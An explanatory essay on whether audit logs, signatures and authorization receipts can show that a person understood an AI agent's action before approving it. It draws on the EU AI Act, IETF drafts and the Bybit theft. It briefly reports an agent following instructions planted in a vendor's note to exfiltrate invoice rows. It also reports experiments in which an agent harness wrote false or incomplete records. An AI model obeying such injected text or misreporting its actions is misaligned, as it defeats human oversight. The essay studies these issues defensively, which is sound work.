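# What audit trails can and cannot show about whether an approver understood an AI agent's action

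## Approvals, records and what it means to understand an action

An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools. It can search an inbox, edit files, run commands, change a database or send a message on someone's behalf. A person states the goal and the agent picks the steps. The agent takes many steps immediately, but before others it pauses and displays an approval prompt, a message that describes the proposed action. It then waits for a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the action, and the software logs the decision. These log entries and the records of what the agent did, arranged in time order, form an audit trail. An organisation would need that trail to support a claim like "a person approves every external email", which is the central claim in a worked case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

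Agents pause for approval because they sometimes choose badly and because outsiders can steer them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note, copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and asks permission to send it. The pause gives a person one chance to catch the mistake. People who work with agents every day want that chance most when an action is hard to reverse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files,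 and 23.4% would never allow deletion.

Automated checks now handle many routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's switch to these checks in its coding agent, after a trial in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If other companies also switch, people will approve fewer actions, and each approval will matter more.

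In a constructed case of that kind, a company's agent asks a manager to approve the deletion of 1,200 "inactive" accounts, which the agent's filter defines as accounts with no login for 24 months. Forty of them belong to paying customers who use the service only through their own programs, which connect to it directly, so nobody ever logs in. The approval prompt is 180 words long, and the manager approves the deletion after 9 seconds.

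### What the record holds

Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, an agent in its Claude desktop app, shows roughly what a real approval record looks like. For each permission decision, Cowork can export an event with the time, sequence number, tool name, decision (accept or reject) and source of the decision. Standard fields add the account identifier, the user's email address and the session. Cowork records the arguments the agent passed to the tool in a separate event, written after the tool has run. It cuts each string at 512 characters and the full set of arguments at about 4,000, so a list of 1,200 accounts would not fit.

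The source field shows whether an "accept" came from a user, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically). If it came from a setting or a hook, there may have been no prompt for anyone to read. So the first thing to establish about an approval is whether a person made it at the time.

The trail for the manager's approval would hold roughly a named account, a time, a deletion tool, "accept", and a user as the source. The event has no field for the text of the approval prompt or for what the manager read or understood. The 9 seconds might also be missing. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code records the time spent waiting on a permission decision only in traces, which are optional and off by default. Those traces leave out the details of the tool's input unless an administrator chooses to include them.

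Zhao's worked case contains a record of the same type. A firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address, and the agent's log holds a timestamped confirmation under the account "user:alvarez". Zhao takes this entry to show only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account. The case includes a worksheet that lists, before anyone opens the logs, which records would settle the firm's claim and what could not be established even if every record survived. The second group includes what the user understood or intended, which signing the log would not establish either.

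### From display to decision

Several things have to happen between the moment a prompt appears and the moment someone presses a button with good reason.

| Step | In the deletion case | Does an ordinary log record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The 180 words appeared on the manager's screen | Only if the system stores the prompt as displayed |
| Looked at | The manager was looking at the prompt and not at another window | No |
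| Read | The manager took in the sentences | No |
| Understood | The manager could say which accounts would go and why that might be a mistake | No |
| Weighed | The manager set a tidier database against the chance of losing customers | No |
| Decided | The manager pressed Approve | Yes, with account, time, action and decision |

Software can record the first and last steps because they happen in software, but the four in between happen in a person. If a system stores the dwell time (the time between the display of the prompt and the decision), that single number covers all four steps and can make the approver's understanding look worse or better than it was. A manager who had worked out the filter with a colleague the day before could understand the request but need only a few seconds to recognise it. Another manager could leave the prompt open for ten minutes while making coffee.

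Practitioners' own accounts suggest that they often skip steps. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, 31.8% check the file named in the request, 25.2% focus on the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default. The options overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are when describing themselves. But even if the figures are accurate, a log would show the same "accept" for someone who reads carefully and someone who approves by default.

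Reading a prompt does not guarantee understanding it either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, discusses a prompt that consists of the command "python3 setup.py". Anyone can read that in a second, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they had expected, yet the log of that approval would be accurate in every field.

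### What counts as understanding

From here on, someone understands an action if they can say what it will do, what it will act on, whether anyone can undo it, and what would make it wrong. This does not require the manager to know how the language model works or to read database code.

Still, the standard requires more than repeating the prompt's label, "delete inactive accounts." The manager would have to know that "inactive" means no login for 24 months, know whether the company could restore the accounts, and be able to name a circumstance in which the deletion would be a mistake, such as when customers use the service without logging in. The last part is the hardest, and a quick look at the data is a poor substitute for it. The 40 customers are one in thirty of the accounts on the list, so a manager who opened ten accounts at random would miss all 40 about 71% of the time. The manager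 would find the problem faster by thinking about what the filter measures.

Attention and agreement are easy to confuse with understanding. Understanding usually requires attention, but a manager could study all 180 words and still not realise that automated access leaves no login. The manager may also agree to the deletion because they want old accounts gone or trust the agent, without knowing what the filter catches. Someone else may understand a deletion thoroughly and think it unwise, but approve it because a superior insists.

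Authority depends on the approver's position. In Zhao's case, the firm's policy required a grant (a permission from a separate authorization server) that named the recipient and the exact attachment. No grant covered the email to the press address. The user's confirmation therefore did not satisfy the policy, and a valid grant would have, whether or not the user understood the email.

Good judgement is the hardest of these to separate from understanding, because people tend to infer one from the other. If the manager knows about the 40 customers and approves anyway, assuming they will complain if they care, the manager has understood the action and made a bad decision. If instead the filter had been sound and all 1,200 accounts had been abandoned, the same click after the same 9 seconds would have been harmless, but the manager would have understood no more than in the original case. Whether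 an approval turns out well or badly is therefore only weak evidence of whether the approver understood the action.

Hossain and colleagues measured decisions and comprehension separately, and their totals show that the two can differ. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt made 164 correct decisions out of 240 (68.3%), but their comprehension score was only 57.1% (137 out of 240). If the study scored comprehension once per decision, as the percentages suggest, people made at least 27 correct decisions about actions for which they failed the comprehension measure. With the most helpful display, comprehension rose to 81.7%, but people still approved 24.2% of the harmful actions. That group made 46 wrong decisions and had only 44 comprehension failures, so on the same assumption, at least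 two wrong decisions were about actions for which people passed the measure. Both figures are minimums, and the true numbers could be much larger. The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

### Checkpoints and comprehension requirements

If people can approve an action this easily without understanding it, it matters whether an oversight procedure requires understanding or only approval. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes much current "human-in-the-loop" design as "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". A checkpoint, like the company's in the deletion case, stops the agent until someone approves or rejects the action, and that person can do so without understanding anything about it. A comprehension requirement would make approval depend on whether the person understands what the agent is about to do.

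Lumbroso objects to approval of an output whose grounds nobody could retrieve afterwards, not to the approval step itself or to short approvals. Someone who has studied the recorded reasons for an action may answer with a single "yes" and still have thought hard about it. The paper defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the approver would have said yes whatever the request contained. By this definition, the manager's click is a rubber stamp if the manager would also have approved a filter of 24 days, or a list of 12,000 accounts. Its speed alone does not make it one, and the log entry does not show whether the manager would have approved those other requests.

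Lumbroso's main negative example comes from courts in Virginia, where judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies saw a checked box recommending an alternative to custody. Judges complied with the state's sentencing guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or imposed a custodial sentence within the guideline range, so they did not have to give a reason for either choice. The state counted compliance every year. An econometric study by Stevenson and Doleac later found that judges gave Black defendants terms 12–24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. That pattern was visible only in the aggregate, because the file on any single sentence did not have to show whether the judge had weighed the recommendation or defaulted. Lumbroso adds that the study cannot show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap.

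As a remedy, Lumbroso proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition under which the choice would have been different, in a form that a third party can test. This is close to the fourth part of the definition of understanding above. An obvious weakness, which Lumbroso concedes, is that filling in the field becomes a formality if nobody checks the entries.

### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

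The EU AI Act also treats records and understanding as separate matters. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and for these it covers records in one article and understanding in another.

Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so that others can trace how a system functioned, spot risks and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum log contents for only one category, remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. That last item is the closest Article 12 comes to covering the approver, and it records only who they were.

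The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output), interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions. Both need "competence, training and authority", which the article lists as separate qualities.

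Article 14 comes much closer than Article 12 to requiring understanding, but it does not require overseers to understand each action they approve. Its wording concerns whether they are able to understand the system. A company could train the manager well and supply clear documentation and a working stop button, yet still have no evidence that the manager understood a particular deletion.

The logs under Article 12 do not automatically prove compliance with Article 14. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers whether a human was able to intervene at a given moment. That depends on whether the person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so, and a log that lists only actions, times and permissions shows neither. Engineers could add both to the log, but an approver's understanding is harder to record because it is not an event in the software.

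Both articles apply later than the EU first planned. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that clears out a customer database does not clearly fall under any of these, so the company in the deletion case may have no duty under either article.

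## What a signed and tamper-evident log proves

If the company ever has to defend the deletion of the 1,200 accounts, it will start with its log, and the customers' lawyers will probably first ask whether anyone has edited it. Engineers have a good answer. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) traces the usual method to Schneier and Kelsey's work on secure audit logs, and proposals for agent logs in 2026 still build on it.

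### Hashes, links, signatures and checkpoints

The software writes each record in a fixed layout, because even a stray space would change the result, and then computes its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the record. SHA-256, the usual function, always gives the same 256 bits for the same input, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A stored hash therefore reveals a later edit to the record, unless whoever made the edit also recomputed the hash. It also can't reveal that a record was removed if its hash was removed with it.

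The next step links the records. The software computes each hash over the record and the hash before it:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ record(i) )

Here ‖ means "joined to", and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Editing an old record, removing one from the middle, or swapping two now changes every later fingerprint.

Suppose, in a toy version of the deletion case, that the company's log does keep the dwell time and holds three records: the agent proposes to delete 1,200 accounts, the manager's account approves after 9 seconds, and the tool reports 1,200 deletions. Each record gets a toy fingerprint, calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the number in the record, and keeping the last three digits. With a starting value of 7, the first record gives 7 × 31 + 1,200 = 1,417, so its fingerprint is 417.

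| Record | Number in it | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 9 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1,200 | 417 | 417 |
| Approval | 9 | 936 | 017 |
| Result | 1,200 | 216 | 727 |

After the customers complain, someone at the company changes the 9 to 90 to make the approval look more careful. An auditor who recomputes the approval's fingerprint gets 017, but the log holds 936. If the forger has replaced 936 with 017, the mismatch moves to the last record, where the auditor gets 727 and the log holds 216. If the forger has replaced that too, the whole chain verifies again. Linking forces a forger to replace every fingerprint from the edited record onward, which is easy for anyone who controls the file.

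Signing a log makes it harder to rewrite. The software that writes the log signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can change the stored file but doesn't have the private key cannot produce a chain of records that verifies, while a company that holds the key still can.

The last step guards against tampering by the company itself by having the software periodically send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor or a timestamping service, which keeps it as a checkpoint. If the company later presents a chain that ends in 727, the outside party can produce the 216 it received. The checkpoint also reveals whether anyone has cut records off the end of the chain, provided the chain included them when the software sent the checkpoint. But if the software sends checkpoints only at midnight and someone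 changes the 9 to 90 on the afternoon it was recorded, the outside party receives only 727 and cannot detect the change.

A dishonest log-keeper could also show different histories to different people. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) recommends that independent witnesses co-sign the checkpoints or compare them with each other. The witnesses need separate management and separate keys, because several witnesses run by one operator provide no more assurance than a single witness.

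If the company has done all this, the log proves that these records existed in this order by the time of the checkpoint, that someone with the key signed them, and that nobody has changed them since.

### Events missing from an intact log

A hash chain can show that the records in a log are intact, but not that every event that should have been recorded was. Shaw gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before a database crash erases the last few seconds of writes. The chain still verifies after the restart because it has lost only its most recent records. An auditor who wants to know who authorised the refund finds no record of it and no sign that one is missing.

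Shaw also produced this failure in an experiment. The system tested decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead and saves every decision to a hash chain before it answers. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with 13 kinds of deliberate fault, every decision that reached a client was in the chain. Shaw then let the database confirm writes before they reached the disk. In five runs with a crash, the system lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw forced these crashes on a single laptop, so the counts do not indicate how often real systems lose records.

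A recorded "allow" also does not prove that the action ran. In the 70 runs, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) reached the client after its two-second deadline, and another 287 entered the chain although the client never got an answer.

A log can lose records under ordinary traffic. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did.

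The program that writes the log can also write a false record. An agent's harness is the code that calls tools for the language model, and it usually writes the record of the run too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain in *Hearsay* and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 times because it only checks whether records have changed since the harness wrote them.

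Dai and colleagues found gaps in unmodified software as well. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls from 19 of 28 runs for this and one similar reason. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

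Reading a log carefully is a poor way to detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, a majority of human readers noticed in only 37% of cases, and they also flagged 10% of the clean records. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and flagged none of 84 clean records. But in all 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined, only the harness wrote to the log, so an outsider's only evidence that a person approved something is the harness's own record.

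### What makes a claim about an agent auditable

An auditor has to know who wrote each record and what that writer could have left out. Zhao turns this into a test for companies' claims about their agents, which a claim like "Our agent is safe" fails. To be auditable, a claim must have four things fixed by the company before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it (with named writers from whom an auditor can obtain them), and the rule for deciding.

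"A person approves every external email" also fails, because it doesn't specify a policy, period or records. In the worked case, Zhao rewrites it as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Zhao's version is narrower than the firm's. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

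The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Zhao follows the claim through five states of evidence. Three systems write the records: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

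| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets it email any domain | Claim undecidable | A configuration does not record any emails |
| B. For one email, the agent's log names a grant, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. Recipient and attachment match | This email complied | Three separate writers agree |
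| C. For the email to the press address, the agent logged a confirmation and the gateway logged delivery, but the server's log has no grant | Claim contradicted, if the server's log is complete | One violation is enough |
| D. For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost that hour of the server's log in a storage migration | This email undecidable | The lost log may have held a grant |
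| E. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable | The agent may have sent it, or a person using the same account |

State E shows how a log can be intact but incomplete. The agent's log passes every cryptographic check, yet the auditor learns of the fourth email only because a different system kept its own list.

Zhao concludes from the case that agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice. There must be evidence that rules out unrecorded actions, such as a log that the agent does not write. The approval must be tied to the details of the action. The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity. Zhao proves that no sound rule can return "supported" without these, assuming that the firm may omit actions from its own records but never invents any, that independent writers are accurate,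 and that any approval they record for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

Real logs can be worse than this, as the invented sentences in the *Hearsay* tests show. Zhao's impossibility results still hold, since a log that can contain inventions proves even less. But some "contradicted" verdicts become less reliable, because they may rely on the agent's own entry to show that it acted. The assumption about account holders also takes for granted that the person using an account is its holder. If a colleague used the manager's unlocked laptop, the server would still record the approval as the manager's. Zhao built the email case for teaching and has not yet tried the method in a real audit.

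### Confirmations, grants and receipts

When a user confirms an action such as the email to the press address, the agent asks for permission in its own window and its software records the user's yes. The evidence of permission therefore comes from the system under scrutiny. The entry may also be vague about what the user agreed to, so a "yes" to sending a summary could later serve as permission to send the raw files.

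With a grant, a separate authorization server asks the person for approval, for example through a phone notification. It checks who is signed in, records the answer and issues a signed token. If the token includes the recipient and the hash of the attachment, it no longer matches when an agent swaps the file, and the mail gateway can refuse delivery. For the deletion, the token would need to contain a hash of the list of 1,200 accounts, because a token that only allowed "delete accounts" would also be valid for a list of 12,000.

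Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) include a rule in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A working group there had adopted it by September 2026, but it is still a work in progress and is not binding. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing which accounts the manager agreed to delete.

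Other IETF drafts are individual proposals with less standing. Of these, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts* ties a person to an action most closely. The approver's own device signs a package that includes a hash of the exact action, the policy version and an expiry time. In the strongest variant, the signing key stays in a phone or security key that requires a fingerprint or PIN for every signature, so the company that runs the approval system cannot forge a signature. Approvers sign refusals in the same way. But an organisation's directory has to connect each key to a real person. The draft also states that a valid receipt does not establish comprehension, an admission made more credible because Schrock's company develops the format and has reason to promise more. A separate problem is that the screen may have displayed a different action from the one the key signed.

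*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven documents that reserve a place for a person's authorization without defining what belongs there. Under the rules Schrock proposes, a field that merely asserts "a human approved" does not count as evidence. A missing approval record also does not prove that nobody approved. It can be used as evidence only if someone signs a statement that they found no approval, listing which sources they searched and when.

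Under a delegation-receipt draft at the IETF, the user signs the scope of the task, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions before the agent does anything. This could prove that the agent stayed within its limits. But the user has not yet seen the individual actions, so the signature is even weaker evidence that they understood any one of them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general format for agent logs. The format uses the same kind of chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps, and marks whether the software wrote each record before or after the action. This matters because a record written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action first.

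A reader of the draft's sample log could also easily mistake the agent's own decision for a person's approval. Just before an agent transfers £500, the log contains a decision record of type "approve" with a confidence of 0.97. In this format, decision records are for choices the agent makes by itself, so no person approved the payment. When a person intervenes, a separate field can hold their identifier, their reason, and what the agent would have done otherwise. Sharif says the format addresses Article 14 of the EU AI Act through this field and the records of escalation to a human. Neither has a place to record what the person knew about the action.

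### Two managers with identical records

Zhao's table of common claims suggests that adding more fields to the log would not be enough to show what the approver understood. Like the worksheet for the email case, the table lists understanding among the things a log cannot show. A short proof in the same work explains why. Zhao applies it to claims about whether actions met a policy, but the reasoning also applies to understanding.

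The manager could have approved the deletion with or without understanding it. In one case, the manager went through the filter with a colleague the day before and understood the deletion, including the risk to paying customers who never log in, but approved it anyway. In the other, the manager had read only the words "delete inactive accounts". In both cases, the manager pressed Approve 9 seconds after the prompt appeared.

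The records of the two histories can be identical. The agent proposed the same list in both, so the hash of the action is the same, as are the account, the time, the decision and the text of the prompt. A strong receipt would not distinguish between the managers, because each would unlock the key with a fingerprint and sign the same package. Some signature methods include a random number, which would make the two signatures differ, but that number is unrelated to what the manager knows. The hash chain and the checkpoint are computed from the records, so they cannot reveal a difference that is not already in them.

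An auditor cannot determine from these records whether the manager understood. The records are the same in both histories, so any method that relies on them must give the same result for both, whether it is a checklist, a statistical model or a very capable AI system. A result of "understood" would be wrong about the second manager, and "did not understand" would be wrong about the first.

The argument holds only if an approver who understood the action and one who didn't could leave identical logs. To rule this out, a log would need at least one entry that must differ when the approver understands. None of the fields in the drafts above meets that requirement. They record what the agent proposed, who was signed in, when, and which button the person pressed, and a person can press the same button at the same moment whether or not they understand the action.

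Approval records can change how likely it is that a manager understood the deletion, even if they can't rule out every alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all managers would understand this deletion, and that 30% of those who understood it would approve it, compared with 90% of those who did not. Then only a quarter of the approvals would come from managers who understood. But the approval log does not contain those percentages. To estimate them, somebody would first have to find out by other means which managers understood.

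The argument applies to a given set of records, so it does not show that understanding is unknowable. A new kind of record can separate histories that looked the same before. In Zhao's email case, the gateway's list includes an email missing from the agent's log. For the deletion, the company could ask the manager which customers the filter might catch by mistake, and store the answer before the approval goes through. Probably only the first manager could name the customers who connect solely through their own programs.

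The same reasoning applies to the longer log. A manager who copied the answer from a colleague could leave the same records as one who worked it out. Each added record can make it rarer or harder for two such histories to produce identical records, but no independent system records a person's understanding the way the mail gateway records the messages that pass through it.

### When a record can support a legal finding

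Janssen examines the limit from the legal side and gives a criterion for when a record from a running agent can establish a fact that a regulator or court needs. The criterion rests on a definition similar to the argument about the two managers. Under that definition, a question can be answered from a record only if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record's content. No such procedure exists if the answer can vary while the record stays the same.

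The criterion covers yes-or-no findings about specific events. It requires the record to classify events in the terms the law uses, for instance by marking data as protected, and to show the relation that the finding depends on, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was still valid when they used it.

In Janssen's main example, one agent in an organisation is allowed to read confidential files about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A plain log shows two permitted actions. The legal question is whether information from the files reached the desk, and even a tamper-proof log cannot show this unless it traces the information from one agent to the other.

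A record of the deletion that met the criterion could establish that the manager had the authority to approve deletions of this kind, that the approval covered this exact list and came before the deletion, and that the manager had the time and the power to stop it. What the manager understood is probably outside the class of findings Janssen set out to cover, because it is a fact about a person rather than about events or permissions. Even if it were included, better labels and relations would not help show it, because both managers would have had the same authority, the same list and the same chance to stop the deletion.

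Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A record can have both and still be false or incomplete. The claim has no experimental support yet, but Janssen has planned a test in which three panels of experts judge the same cases, one from plain logs, one from logs that also trace where information came from, and one from records with both features. If the panel with plain logs did as well as the panel with full records, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

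### Why the log is still worth keeping

A company worried about whether approvers understand an agent's actions still needs to keep good logs. Kasselman and colleagues require enough monitoring to reconstruct afterwards what an agent did and under what authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for this, under the name auditability, and advises developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and the agent's reasoning. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

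A good log cannot establish that an approver understood an action, but it can rule that out. If the log records that the agent added accounts to the list after the manager approved it, the manager cannot have understood the final version when approving it. Zhao's verdicts are lopsided in the same way, because one authenticated email can contradict the firm's claim, while supporting the claim requires evidence about every email.

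Above all, the log lets an examiner question the manager and check the answers. If the company had kept only the word "accept" and a time, the manager could respond to a question about the forty customers by saying the list was shorter that day, and nobody could show otherwise. Nor could an examiner test what the manager knew about the filter, because there would be no record of the original filter to check the manager's answer against.

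Sharif's format protects privacy by logging hashes of a tool's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. A hash can confirm that a list is the one the manager approved, but nobody can recover the list from the hash. If the company deletes the original list, the record of the approval will still be intact, but the company will have no way to find out what the manager approved.

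## What the approver was shown

If the company has kept a sound log and the full list of 1,200 accounts, it can prove which deletion the manager's approval covered. But the signature does not cover what the manager saw on the screen when deciding. Signing software computes a signature from a string of bits, such as the encoded deletion request, while separate software turns bits into words for a person to read. If the display software shows the wrong words, the signature is still valid, even though the manager approved an action that was not correctly described to them.

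### What you see is what you sign

"What you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, is engineers' name for the principle that people should see exactly what their signature covers. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the term in 1998. *See what you sign* (Weber, 1998) addresses the same problem.

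Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody can satisfy the phrase literally, because a signer never sees the bits, only one of many possible representations of them. They propose a different requirement: what the signer saw and what anyone sees when checking the signature later must have the same meaning, at any time and on any computer. As a formula:

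F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the signed string of bits, F_S is the processing that displays it to the signer, F_V is the processing that displays it to the person checking, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The displays don't have to look alike. For example, a poor fax of an order is still the same order if it is complete and unambiguous.

For the deletion, an auditor who opens the record a year later would see a request with the same meaning as the one the manager saw. That would help, but the formula compares the two displays with each other, not with the action's effects. If the manager and the auditor both see "delete inactive accounts", the formula holds even though neither has learned about the 40 paying customers.

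Even for an ordinary document, a valid signature may not show what the signer saw. Alsaid and Mitchell's *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* describes files with built-in scripts that change the displayed text after signing, while the signature still verifies. In other systems, the signer has no reliable display. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* examines online signing in Estonia, where the service provider supplies a hash and the signer signs it without being able to check which document it came from.

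The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signing XML documents recommends that, if a signature is supposed to convey a person's judgement or consent, software should secure the information it presented to that person as exactly as is practical. While the working group was drafting this passage, its co-chair, Reagle (1999), suggested that applications should "ensure signers understand the actual resulting content that is being signed". The published passage refers only to what the software presented, which engineers can at least secure.

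### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, was at home in Singapore when he approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Two other executives also had to sign, because Bybit did not let anyone move the money alone. Half an hour later, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), the chief financial officer called and told him that all of the exchange's ether, a digital currency, was gone. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government.

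Bybit collected its signatures through software from another company, Safe. Investigators found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to make the signers' screens display a legitimate transfer while the signers authorised a different one. Bybit (2025) announced that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Bybit had an interest in that finding, but The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Safe also confirmed the attack came through its developer's machine.

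A tamper-evident log would not have revealed anything wrong with these approvals. The right people signed with their own keys, and their signatures matched the transaction that ran. Having three signers did not help much either, because all three relied on the same interface, and a fourth executive would probably have seen the same false display.

The signers could also have looked at the hardware device that held their keys, which can show transaction details on its own screen. An analyst from Chainalysis, a firm that helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without checking the full details there. Checking might not have helped. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement, that wallets often display this information in formats that are accurate but hard to interpret without technical knowledge. A few days after the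 theft, the former head of the rival exchange Binance asked whether the signers had been unable to read the transaction or had failed to verify it properly, and their signatures are consistent with both explanations.

The Block reports that the attackers restored the normal interface two minutes after the theft, so anyone who later opened it to see what the executives had seen would have found nothing unusual. Investigators had to work from traces on the signers' computers and from web archives.

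### Readable transaction descriptions

The cryptocurrency industry's main answer is to have the wallet (the software or device that holds the signing key) translate each transaction into plain language. An earlier standard, EIP-712, gave signers labelled fields such as the amount and the recipient. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it a step forward but not enough. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) explains that labels fall short because developers choose function names for other developers, and because the same whole number could be a percentage, a date or a sum of money.

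Under ERC-7730, the developers of an application write a file that describes each of its functions. The wallet checks that the file applies to the program the transaction will call, then fills in a template such as "Send {value} to {to}" with the transaction's data. If the raw value is 250000000 and the currency has six decimal places, the signer sees 250. As long as the wallet, not the website, produces the display, a compromised website cannot change the displayed figure without also changing the transaction.

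The signer now has to trust whoever wrote the description. Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers could submit misleading files to a registry, give a worthless token the name of a well-known one, or use very long values to push important details off the screen. If a transaction contains one call inside another and the wallet has no description for the inner call, it may display only a hash, which the signer can't read.

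In May 2026, Bruikman announced the launch of Clear Signing as an open standard that uses the ERC-7730 format. The Ethereum Foundation stewards the public registry that holds the description files, and independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy. Each wallet decides which sources to trust. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* points out how hard it will be to cover millions of programs and dozens of wallets, and ERC-7730 is still a draft. The description accompanies the transaction but is not part of it, so someone who later has only the signed transaction cannot tell which description the signer saw, or whether the wallet displayed one.

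### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law can take a simpler approach because two facts about a payment nearly always matter, the amount and the payee. When a bank has to confirm a customer's identity with strong authentication, such as a password plus a phone, Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires it to make the payer aware of both facts and generate a code specific to them. A code for €100 to a landlord therefore does not authorise €1,000 to a stranger. The European Banking Authority notes that the rule does not prescribe a technical method.

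For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the specified payees. In the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, someone asks whether the payer has to be aware of every payee in the batch. The deletion raises the same problem, since a code can cover exactly the 1,200 accounts while the manager sees only how many there are.

The EBA and the European Central Bank (2025) reported that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, and that fraud in 2024 was about 0.002% of the value of transactions. But criminals increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves. *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (Payment Expert, 2025) reports that fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.5 billion that year, and that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of this.

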